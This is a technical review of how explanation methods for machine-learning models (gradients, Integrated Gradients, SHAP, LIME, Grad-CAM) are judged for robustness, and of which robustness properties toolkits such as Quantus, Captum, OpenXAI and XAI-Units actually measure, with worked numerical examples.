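# Robustness in toolkits and benchmarks for evaluating AI explanations

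## How attribution explanations work and what it means for one to be robust

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. For example, a bank's model may reject a loan application after processing forty numbers about the applicant. An explanation method often ranks the numbers that most influenced the decision. Researchers also build software that scores explanations on properties such as robustness. Broadly, an explanation is robust if it stays the same under changes that should not matter. Authors disagree about which changes those are, and an explanation method can be robust to one kind of change but not another.

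Most of the literature is about feature attributions. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a column in a loan application, a pixel in a photograph, or a word in a sentence. An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output.

### How the main methods produce an attribution

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It takes little computation, but an important feature can have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

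Sundararajan and colleagues instead propose Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input. A feature's score is its average gradient multiplied by the change in its value from the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores of all features always add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the baseline.

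SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds features to the input one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each feature by the average change in the output when it is added. Exact calculation with d features requires evaluating 2^d combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about twenty features, beyond which most versions of SHAP approximate the scores.

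LIME needs no access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how it learns a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. LIME generates random variants of the input and records the model's output on each. It then fits a linear formula with few terms to these outputs, giving closer variants more weight, and uses the formula's coefficients as the scores.

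Grad-CAM applies to image networks with convolutional layers, which turn a picture into a stack of smaller grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid in the last such layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the picture, producing a coarse heatmap.

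These methods can give different results without any of them being broken. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". The baseline matters as much as the method. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two numbers and the input is (1, 1). Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only the second number changes between that baseline and the input.

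### Why scoring an explanation is hard

Researchers can check a classifier's predictions against known labels. They usually can't check attributions this way, because they would need to know what the network computes, which is what people use explanations to find out. When an attribution looks odd, the method may have misrepresented a sound model or accurately represented a bad one.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of metrics for explanations, illustrates the difficulty with two heatmaps and four possible situations. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog.

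| | The method reports correctly | The method misreports |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the dog | Heatmap on the dog | Heatmap on the background |
| The model used the background | Heatmap on the background | Heatmap on the dog |

A heatmap that highlights the dog reassures the viewer, but it can also appear when both the model and the method have failed. If it highlights the background instead, something went wrong, but the viewer can't tell from the heatmap whether to repair the model or discard the method. Robustness is ambiguous in the same way. If an explanation changes sharply after a tiny edit to the input, the method may be erratic, or the model may have started computing its answer differently.

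A plausible appearance is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that heatmaps for image classifiers can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no connection with the classifier. More careful tests also have problems. One common test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's output falls, but the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another measures how much of the attribution lands inside a hand-drawn box around the object, which gives an accurate explanation a low score whenever the model used the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data,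 a faulty model and a faulty attribution method, so they set mathematical requirements for the method instead.

Explanations can be evaluated with user studies or computed metrics. A user study can establish whether an explanation helps a loan officer to catch mistakes, but it is slow and expensive, and participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations over accurate explanations of a model that works in unexpected ways. A metric is a formula that needs no participants, so it is cheap and repeatable. However, it is a proxy for what people need, and Dembinsky and colleagues observe that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Robustness suits computed metrics because measuring it means comparing large numbers of explanations with one another. Nauta and colleagues found that, of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, one in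 three used neither approach and offered only anecdotal examples, while one in five included a user study.

A toolkit is a software library of such metrics. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, apply the word to any software that does more than implement a single metric, such as Quantus, a widely used library for scoring attributions. A benchmark also fixes the data, models and metrics, so that different explanation methods are tested in the same way. A project can be both. OpenXAI, for example, supplies metrics and datasets and runs a public leaderboard.

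### Five kinds of robustness

The kinds of robustness differ in what changes while the explanation should stay the same. For example, a bank might refuse an applicant a loan and cite high debts as the main reason in its letter.

Input stability is robustness to small changes in the input. Suppose the applicant corrects her income from €41,200 to €41,250, and the bank refuses her again, but the new letter gives a short credit history as the reason. Comparing the two explanations makes sense only if the decision has barely changed. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine text, images and other data, includes this condition in its definition. Software usually estimates input stability by making random changes to the input and measuring how much the explanation changes.

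Worst-case stability is robustness to the most damaging change within an allowed range, however rare. A thousand random edits to the application might leave the letter as it was, while one particular combination removes the applicant's postcode from the list of reasons. A bank that wanted to hide its use of postcodes would search for that combination, which random sampling can easily miss. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, defines one of its scores as the maximum change in the explanation over all permitted edits but computes it from random ones, so the reported figure can understate the true maximum but never overstate it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately measures the typical change instead, arguing that ordinary operation rarely involves an adversary.

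Model-change stability is robustness to retraining, fine-tuning or replacing the model with an equally accurate one. Suppose the bank retrains its model, and the new model refuses the same applicant with the same confidence, but the letter gives a different reason. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Sengupta and colleagues require explanations to stay stable across updates that hardly affect predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the general requirement because two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning, so two different explanations may both be right. Nauta and colleagues cite a narrower demand, that retrained models should share explanations when they follow the same reasoning path. This demand is reasonable but hard to apply, because the reasoning path is usually unknown. A low stability score is useful information for the applicant, who may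 spend a year paying off debts that don't appear in the next model's explanation, but it does not by itself count against the explanation method.

Repeat stability is agreement between the explanations one method gives when it is run repeatedly on the same input and model. LIME can give different explanations from run to run because each run draws new random variants of the input, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies that sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Fixing the random seed makes the runs match but doesn't make the explanation more certain, since another seed could still have produced a different one. A plain gradient involves no random draw, so it does not have this problem.

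Implementation consistency is agreement between different software versions of the same method or metric. It is missing when two branches of the bank install different packages for the same explanation method and their letters differ. Metrics can also vary between packages. Le and colleagues took a single image of a handwritten digit and computed Infidelity, a measure of how badly an attribution predicts the effect of altering the input. For Integrated Gradients, the original code gave 1.21 and Quantus gave 24,780, both on default settings. Le and colleagues explained the gap by the packages' different default ways of altering the image. All the versions they ran ranked three explanation methods in the same order, so comparisons within one package still had some value.

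### Robust predictions and faithful explanations

The robustness of an explanation is separate from the robustness of the model's predictions. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) discusses, in connection with the EU's AI Act, a standard that defines a robust AI system as one that maintains its level of performance under any circumstances. If a loan model refuses the same applicant after every small correction to the application, its predictions are steady even if the stated reasons change each time.

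Robustness also differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. A method that printed "high debts" on every letter would be perfectly robust but useless, because its output would not depend on the model. Real methods can come close to this. Sarpong and Commey report that Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produces much the same heatmaps when random numbers replace the network's weights.

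A faithful explanation can also change abruptly. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two numbers returns 0.50 for both (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50), but the output comes entirely from the first number in one case and entirely from the second in the other. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives attributions of (0.50, 0) and (0, 0.50). Both are accurate, but the large change between them would lower the explanation's score on a metric of input stability.

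### One word for several properties

Papers use the same terms for different properties, so comparing their results can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues require "sensitivity", meaning that a method gives a non-zero score to a feature whenever changing that feature alone changes the prediction. In *DocXEval*, lower sensitivity is better. "Consistency" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* means that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Nauta and colleagues use it to mean that identical inputs should have identical explanations, and extend it to different models that give the same outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues apply it only to repeated runs.

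"Continuity" usually refers to small changes in the input, but Dembinsky and colleagues also include deliberate manipulation of the input or the underlying model. They chose the word to avoid confusion with the robustness of models. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* notes that "stability" is often a synonym for robustness, but it also describes a rumour detection study that applied the term to feature rankings from models trained on different portions of the data. Sundararajan and colleagues use "implementation invariance" to mean that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions.

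The table matches the five terms defined above with some of the names used elsewhere. "Stability", "continuity", "sensitivity" and "consistency" are too ambiguous to use without a qualifier, except in the names of particular metrics and properties.

| Term | What changes | Names in other works |
|---|---|---|
| Input stability | The input, slightly | "Continuity" in Nauta and colleagues; "average sensitivity" in *DocXEval* |
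| Worst-case stability | The input, in the most damaging permitted way | "Max sensitivity" in *DocXEval*; part of "continuity" in Dembinsky and colleagues |
| Model-change stability | The model | "Model-evolution consistency" in Sengupta and colleagues; part of "consistency" in Nauta and colleagues |
| Repeat stability | Only the run | "Consistency" in Dembinsky and colleagues |
| Implementation consistency | The software | "Cross-toolkit reproducibility" in Le and colleagues |

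## What existing toolkits and benchmarks measure

Most of the metrics in toolkits measure qualities other than robustness. *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, the documentation for version 0.6.0 of the Quantus library, lists 37 metrics in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic properties (mathematical requirements, such as scores adding up to the right total). Eight of them are robustness metrics. The others help in interpreting a robustness score, because a stable explanation can still be wrong.

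### Faithfulness: infidelity and feature deletion

By the count of Le and colleagues, more toolkits implement Infidelity than any other metric. It treats an attribution as a forecast. Suppose a tester subtracts a change I from the input x, so that the output falls by f(x) − f(x − I). Multiplying the change in each feature by that feature's score, and adding up the products, gives the fall that the attribution Φ predicts. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted fall and the actual one:

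INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(IᵀΦ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

E stands for the average over the changes that the tester draws. For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 1), lowering x₁ by 0.5 lowers the output by 1. The attribution (2, 1) predicts this fall exactly, so the gap is zero. The attribution (1, 2) predicts a fall of only 0.5, so the squared gap is 0.25. Lowering x₂ by 0.5 lowers the output by 0.5, but (1, 2) predicts a fall of 1, so the squared gap is again 0.25. The infidelity of (1, 2) over these two changes is 0.25.

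The metric penalises scale as well as error. An attribution of (20, 10) weights the features in the right proportion, but its infidelity over the same two changes is about 50.6. Captum's *Metrics*, the documentation for the metrics in a popular library of explanation methods, describes an optional correction, off by default, which multiplies the predicted falls by the constant that best fits them to the actual ones. Here the constant is 0.1, which reduces the score of (20, 10) to zero.

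A second mistake is to treat a total contribution as a rate. A gradient is a rate per unit of change, whereas Integrated Gradients normally reports a feature's total contribution. If x₁ is 3 in the same model, its total contribution from a baseline of zero is 6. Lowering x₁ by 1.5 lowers the output by 3, but multiplying 1.5 by 6 predicts a fall of 9. The correct calculation multiplies 6 by the fraction of x₁ removed, one half, which gives 3. Captum has a setting for this calculation, and a user who overlooks it will give a correct explanation a bad score.

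Deletion metrics need only a ranking of the features. Pixel Flipping replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a fixed value such as black, records the class score, and repeats with the next pixels. The class score should fall early if the attribution is faithful. The result depends on the replacement value, and Quantus prints a warning about this in its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*. A variant called ROAD replaces the pixels with noisy estimates of their values, which leaves a less artificial picture than black patches do.

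*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations on tabular data by perturbing the features that an explanation marks as important and measuring how far the predicted probability moves, then doing the same for the unimportant features. For a logistic regression model on Adult Income, a dataset of 45,222 people, perturbing the features LIME marked as important moved the prediction by 0.126, compared with 0.063 for the unimportant ones. Random importance scores gave 0.043 and 0.130. LIME's two figures were much closer on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, at 0.076 and 0.073. A method can therefore be among the best on a dataset even when the features it marks as unimportant affect the prediction, as a group, almost as much as those it marks as important.

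### Agreement with a known answer

Both kinds of metric infer faithfulness from how the model responds. A known-answer test instead compares the explanation with a correct one, which requires a model or dataset whose designer knows which inputs matter. The simplest approach is to generate data by a known rule, but a model trained on the data may not follow that rule. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset in which the labels depend only on features A and B, while C and D are correlated with them. A model could predict accurately from C and D, and an explanation that correctly named C and D would then fail the test.

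Agarwal and colleagues' generator avoids this by making the features independent. It places the data in well-separated clusters, and in each cluster a random mask determines which features influence the label. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will rely on the intended features. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, object that real training produces imperfect models, which the guarantee does not cover.

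OpenXAI compares an explanation with the known answer in six ways. Suppose the three most important features are income, debts and age, in that order, and an explanation lists income, age and savings. Feature agreement is 2/3, because two of the three features match. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only income is in the right position. Other measures also require the sign of each score to match, or compare the order of every pair of features.

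On the HELOC dataset with logistic regression, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both scored a perfect 1.000 for feature agreement. LIME scored 0.910, SHAP 0.195 and random numbers 0.149. This pattern would be expected if the reference answer is the model's list of coefficients, which a gradient reproduces up to a constant. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, so it measures something else, and its low score does not establish that it is barely better than chance.

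#### Handcrafted networks

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network has one known behaviour. They pair each network with matching synthetic data, and compare each pair to a unit test in software engineering, which checks one function at a time. They compute the reference scores by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero.

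One test covers features for which a value of zero is informative, such as a patient's heart rate. InputXGradient multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, so it always gives a feature with a value of zero a score of zero. Its mean squared error on this test was 11.899, compared with 0.000 for Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and several other methods.

Another test has features that cancel each other. A normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but much less so if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the handcrafted network, the cancellation pushes internal gradients to zero, so gradient-based methods assign no importance to either feature. Their error was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling many combinations of features. KernelSHAP had the largest error, 0.470, which Lee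 and colleagues attribute to its linear approximation. In an ordinary trained network, the error of Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, fell to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so failures on a handcrafted network may overstate what happens in practice.

These tests also revealed a software fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, an explanation method that compares each neuron's activity on the real input with its activity on a baseline. On a network with some deliberately irrelevant inputs, Captum's version had an average error of 62.9, where a correct method should score close to zero. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied when explaining the final probabilities. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends this step for the raw class scores from which a network calculates those probabilities.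 Explaining the raw scores reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the normalisation reduced it to zero.

XAI-Units also covers language models, which few toolkits do. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, so a good attribution should concentrate on that word. On the version that responds most reliably, a method that removes one piece of text at a time scored a perfect 1.000, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. A likely reason is that Integrated Gradients relies on intermediate inputs that don't correspond to actual words.

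Only one of the tests concerns robustness. It uses functions such as ReLU(x − 100), whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 100 although the output hardly changes there. The benchmark is built around known answers, but Lee and colleagues have no reference attribution for this case. They instead use Captum's sensitivity metric, which records the largest relative change in the attribution over a few small random edits to the input, so lower scores mean more stable attributions. Sampled Shapley values scored 0.825 and Integrated Gradients 1.896. On trained networks, the gap widened to 0.999 against 17.943. These scores measure how much an attribution changes, but the benchmark has no value that a correct explanation should reach.

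#### Removing parts of the input

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, obtain the known answer from the model's own output. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with separable parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The importance of part Sⱼ is the change in the output when it disappears:

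gⱼ = f(x) − f(x \ Sⱼ)

Deleting part of a photograph usually produces an image unlike those the model was trained on. FunnyBirds avoids this because its training data already include birds with missing parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduce the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then convert each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to successive points along it. Removing a wing changes a known stretch of the series. For tabular data, they use three features with 100 steps each and measure how much the output changes when one feature moves down one step.

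They scored nine explanation methods, mainly with a similarity measure that treats the known and estimated importances as shares of a whole and adds up the smaller of the two shares for each feature. If the true shares are (0.7, 0.3) and the explanation gives (0.4, 0.6), the similarity is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. On the silhouettes, no method exceeded 0.380. On the time series, the best score was 0.522, from RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and observes the effect. KernelSHAP scored 0.007 on the same data. On the tabular data, the plain gradient scored 0.980, Integrated Gradients 0.642 and LIME 0.560.

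The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of method. LIME had the lowest similarity on the silhouettes, at 0.293, but the highest score, 0.932, on a measure of how well an attribution separates relevant from irrelevant locations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME found the bird because it worked on image segments that already separated the bird from the background. It did not distribute importance correctly among the bird's parts.

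The gradient does well on tabular data, but the test favors it because the reference answer is the effect of moving a feature by one hundredth of its range, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. Take the earlier model, 2x₁ + x₂, with input (0.1, 0.9). Lowering x₁ and x₂ separately by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.02 and 0.01, so x₁ is more important. Setting each to zero separately, as XAI-Units usually does, reduces the output by 0.2 and 0.9, so x₂ is more important. Both answers describe the model correctly. A known-answer test removes uncertainty about the model, but its designer still has to decide what "important" means, and methods based on the same definition have an advantage.

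### Localisation, complexity and randomisation

Localisation metrics check whether an attribution falls on the object in an image. The Pointing Game uses only the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if it lies on the object. Relevance Mass Accuracy divides the positive attribution inside the object's outline by all the positive attribution in the image. If the positive scores add up to 8 across the image and 6 inside the outline, the result is 0.75.

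Such a score depends as much on the model as on the explanation method. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained image classifiers on them. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, Integrated Gradients put about 95% of its attribution inside the shape. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the classifier learned to use the background, and Integrated Gradients put 53% inside the shape.

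Complexity metrics favor explanations that use few features. Quantus' Complexity converts the absolute attribution scores into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. With four features, an attribution that gives all the credit to one of them scores 0. Shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) score 0.94, and equal shares score 1.39, the maximum. A related metric counts the scores above a threshold. Neither metric uses the model, so an explanation that picks one feature at random gets a perfect result.

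In randomisation tests, stability counts against an explanation method. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and measures how much the new explanations differ from the original. A method whose heatmaps stay the same can't be describing what the network learned. The Random Logit Test compares the explanation for the chosen class with the explanation for another class, which should also differ. A method that returned one fixed heatmap for every input, class and model would score perfectly on input stability but fail both tests, which is a good reason to run them alongside any robustness metric.

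Quantus has two newer versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each explanation over several noisy copies of the input before comparing explanations, which reduces the effect of random speckle. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the explanation's entropy rises, instead of comparing heatmaps. This is based on the assumption that an explanation of a random network should be more spread out.

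### What toolkits covered in 2023

Le and colleagues provide the baseline for judging how much has changed. They searched GitHub in December 2022, added results from a general web search and the programme of a major conference, and kept the 17 toolkits that had at least one metric for evaluating explanations. Two annotators then matched 86 metrics to the Co-12, the twelve properties of good explanations that Nauta and colleagues proposed.

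| Co-12 property | Meaning | Coverage in the 17 toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | Several toolkits |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | A few metrics |
| Consistency | Identical inputs, or models with identical outputs, have the same explanations | One toolkit |
| Continuity | Similar inputs have similar explanations | Several toolkits |
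| Contrastivity | The explanation distinguishes the outcome from alternatives | A few metrics |
| Covariate complexity | How complicated the interactions between features in the explanation are | None |
| Compactness | Size of the explanation | A few metrics |
| Composition | Format and structure | None |
| Confidence | Information about probability or uncertainty | None |
| Context | Relevance to the user's needs | None |
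| Coherence | Agreement with what people know about the subject | Several toolkits |
| Controllability | How far the user can interact with the explanation | None |

No toolkit covered more than six of the twelve properties. Quantus covered six, and eight toolkits covered only one. Some of the gaps are unsurprising because, as Le and colleagues note, controllability, confidence and context may suit user studies better than automatic scoring.

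Continuity, the property closest to input stability, was among the best covered, but only for some kinds of data. For feature attributions, the toolkits had eight continuity metrics for images, seven for tables, two for graphs and none for text. Some of the original papers define their metrics broadly enough to include text, so the lack of text metrics was partly a lack of software support. The annotators counted a property as covered if a toolkit had even one metric for it, so coverage doesn't show that the property is measured well.

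In 2023, researchers could find code for the rarer kinds of robustness, but not in the libraries that most people used. Both metrics for consistency were in XAI-Eval, a small project that compares heatmaps for medical images. Le and colleagues put these metrics, Consistency and Repeatability, under "implementation invariance", the requirement that models with the same outputs have the same explanations. The only metric with "worst-case" in its name was in Safari, another small project. Each project had two stars on GitHub, compared with 271 for Quantus. On a five-point scale for maintenance, XAI-Eval scored 0 and Safari 2.

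### A wider inventory of the literature

Le and colleagues examined only published software, while Dembinsky and colleagues surveyed the research literature and found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics. They sorted these metrics into 41 groups, each containing metrics that work in similar ways, and replaced the Co-12 with seven desirable properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

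The two inventories count different things, so the difference between 86 metrics and 41 groups does not measure progress. The lists of properties are easier to compare. Both include continuity and consistency, which suggests wide agreement that an explanation's behaviour under change deserves its own category, separate from its accuracy. However, the lists define these properties differently. Dembinsky and colleagues limit consistency to repeated runs, so a toolkit could score all seven of their properties without testing whether explanations stay stable when the model changes.

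### What the current software contains

Quantus has grown since 2023 but has kept its focus. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) count 36 metrics in it, one fewer than its documentation, because they leave out Completeness. Le and colleagues reported in 2023 that the developers planned to support text next, and the documentation for version 0.6.0 still describes language data as "next up".

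Quantus lists eight metrics under robustness: Local Lipschitz Estimate, Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity, Continuity, Consistency and three "relative stability" scores. All except Consistency compare the explanations of an input and a slightly altered copy. Consistency estimates the probability that inputs with the same explanation also have the same predicted label, so it would not detect an explanation that changes after a tiny edit. Quantus puts Sufficiency, a closely related metric, in the faithfulness category. It puts Input Invariance, which adds a constant shift to the input and checks that the attribution stays the same, in the axiomatic category, although Le and colleagues class it under continuity. The number of metrics under a heading is therefore only a rough guide to what a library tests.

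For metrics in every category, Quantus also warns that the original authors have not verified its versions and that a metric may not measure what they claimed.

Captum has many explanation methods but only two metrics, Infidelity and a sensitivity score. Le and colleagues matched the sensitivity score with Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus, but Captum's current documentation describes a maximum, so Max-Sensitivity is the better match. Both libraries take the largest change among random edits, by default 10 in Captum and 200 in Quantus, rather than searching for the maximum.

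Eight of OpenXAI's eleven metrics measure faithfulness, and the other three are the relative stability scores that Quantus now also includes. OpenXAI also compares every score between groups of people, such as men and women. An overall average would hide the problem if an explanation method were much less stable for a minority. In the experiments they report in detail, Agarwal and colleagues apply this comparison to faithfulness and find gaps between men and women for several methods. The first release handled only tabular data.

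Among the benchmarks, LATEC, by Klein and colleagues, covers computer vision. Dembinsky and colleagues record 20 metrics in it, under faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

#### Time series

Peter and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025 and began with 589 distinct projects. Six remained after they removed those that were little used, could not be installed as packages or did not claim to support time series. Only three of the six, Quantus, time_interpret and XTSC-Bench, score explanations. Together they contain 52 metrics, of which 50 are general-purpose. Peter and colleagues judged that 44 of those 50 could be applied to time series. The other two metrics were designed for time series, and both compare an attribution with a known answer.

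None of the robustness metrics in the three libraries was designed for time series. time_interpret has one general stability metric, and XTSC-Bench borrows Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity from Quantus. The gap matters because many metrics treat features as independent, whereas neighbouring moments in a recording usually depend on one another. Peter and colleagues point out that a small change to one frequency can alter the whole signal over time, so whether a change is small depends on how one represents the data. The Attribution Stability Indicator of 2023 measures stability for time series, but none of the three libraries includes it.

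#### Evaluation outside the toolkits

Unlike the metric libraries, XAI-Arena (September 2026) uses language models to judge explanations. Its listed dimensions do not include robustness. To score robustness, a judge would need to see explanations for several related inputs, or from several runs or models.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes four criteria for explanations in medical devices: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Consistency is how little explanations vary between similar inputs, a form of robustness called input stability. A device could satisfy this criterion and still give doctors a different explanation for the same scan after its manufacturer retrained the model.

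### Which kinds of robustness the toolkits test

Toolkits measure robustness, but nearly all of them measure only input stability. Several report the maximum over a random sample, which is not a test of worst-case stability.

Some of the gaps result from how the software runs a metric. A standard call to a metric in Quantus supplies one model, a batch of inputs and either finished attributions or a function that computes them. Finished attributions are enough for a complexity score. Measuring input stability requires the function, because the software must also explain the altered inputs. Measuring stability under model changes would require a second trained model, which the standard call does not accept. The randomisation tests need only one model because they scramble its weights, but a scrambled model cannot replace a second model that is as accurate as the first.

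Repeat stability has no such obstacle, because the software could call the same function twice on the same input and compare the results. Its absence from the large libraries therefore seems to be a matter of priorities. Testing implementation consistency requires comparing two packages, and the existing evidence comes from researchers who made that comparison themselves. XAI-Units instead found the fault in Captum's DeepLIFT by comparing a single package with a known answer.

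The last column of the table gives the basis for each row. The rows for Quantus and Captum are based on their current documentation. The other rows are based on papers and surveys, so they may omit features added in later versions of the software. "Sampled" means that the toolkit tries random edits and reports the largest change among them, without searching for the worst case.

| Toolkit | Input stability | Worst-case stability | Model-change stability | Repeat stability | Implementation consistency | Basis |
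|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Yes, seven metrics under robustness | Sampled | No | No | No | Quantus, version 0.6.0 |
| Captum | Yes, one metric | Sampled | No | No | No | Captum, current documentation |
| OpenXAI | Yes, three metrics | Sampled | No | No | No | Agarwal and colleagues, 2022 |
| XAI-Units | Yes, using Captum's metric | Sampled | No | No | No | Lee and colleagues, 2025 |
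| time_interpret | Yes, one metric | Sampled | No | No | No | Peter and colleagues, 2026 |
| XTSC-Bench | Yes, two metrics from Quantus | Sampled | No | No | No | Peter and colleagues, 2026 |
| Shapash | Yes, for tabular data | No | No | No | No | Le and colleagues, 2023 |
| GraphXAI | Yes, for graphs | No | No | No | No | Le and colleagues, 2023 |
| Safari | Yes, for images | Yes, a dedicated metric | No | No | No | Le and colleagues, 2023 |
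| XAI-Eval | No | No | A metric named Consistency | A metric named Repeatability | No | Le and colleagues, 2023 |

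## How toolkits score stability under small input changes

Most input-stability metrics compare the explanation of an input with those of many slightly altered copies and report the largest or the average change. They differ in how they alter the input, how they measure distance and what they divide the result by. Because of these differences, the same pair of explanations can score 1 on one metric and 28,000 on another.

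### A worked example

The model f = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. When the input changes from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the output stays at 1.00.

The gradient depends only on which input is larger, so it flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when the second input becomes the larger one. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero flips too, because the same input is larger along the whole path.

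Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added, starting from zero. Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and x₂ then contributes nothing. Adding x₂ first raises the output to 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for x₁. The score of x₁ is therefore (1.00 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505, and the score of x₂ is (0 + 0.99)/2 = 0.495. After the move, the two scores swap.

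| Method | Attribution at (1.00, 0.99) | Attribution at (0.99, 1.00) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 1.41 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.0141 |

The last column is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The input moved a Euclidean distance of 0.0141. The metrics below measure the size of the flip, not whether it misrepresents the model.

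### Local Lipschitz Estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio near the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all x′ within ε of x

Here e(x) is the attribution for x, and ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The metric estimates the smallest such multiple around one input.

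For the pair in the example, the ratio is 1.41/0.0141 = 100 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and 1 for the Shapley values. The full metric takes the maximum ratio over the whole neighbourhood, which can be higher. The two inputs tie at (0.995, 0.995), which is half as far from the starting point as (0.99, 1.00), and the gradient flips just beyond the tie. The gradient's ratio therefore approaches 200, while the ratio for the Shapley values never exceeds about 1.14. The gradient's ratio grows without limit as the starting point nears the tie, and would approach 20,000 from a starting point of (1.00, 0.9999).

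Finding the maximum is difficult because many explanation methods are slow and provide no gradient to guide the search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new copy based on earlier results. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per feature and 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. Toolkits usually draw copies at random instead. For example, the Lipschitz metric in the time_interpret library (Python package tint) draws 10 copies within a radius of 0.02 by default.

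Small continuous edits make little sense for categories such as the type of a criminal charge. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare only real examples that lie within ε of each other. They applied this version to about 600 test cases from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. This method needs no search, but it can't assess an input that has no close neighbours in the data.

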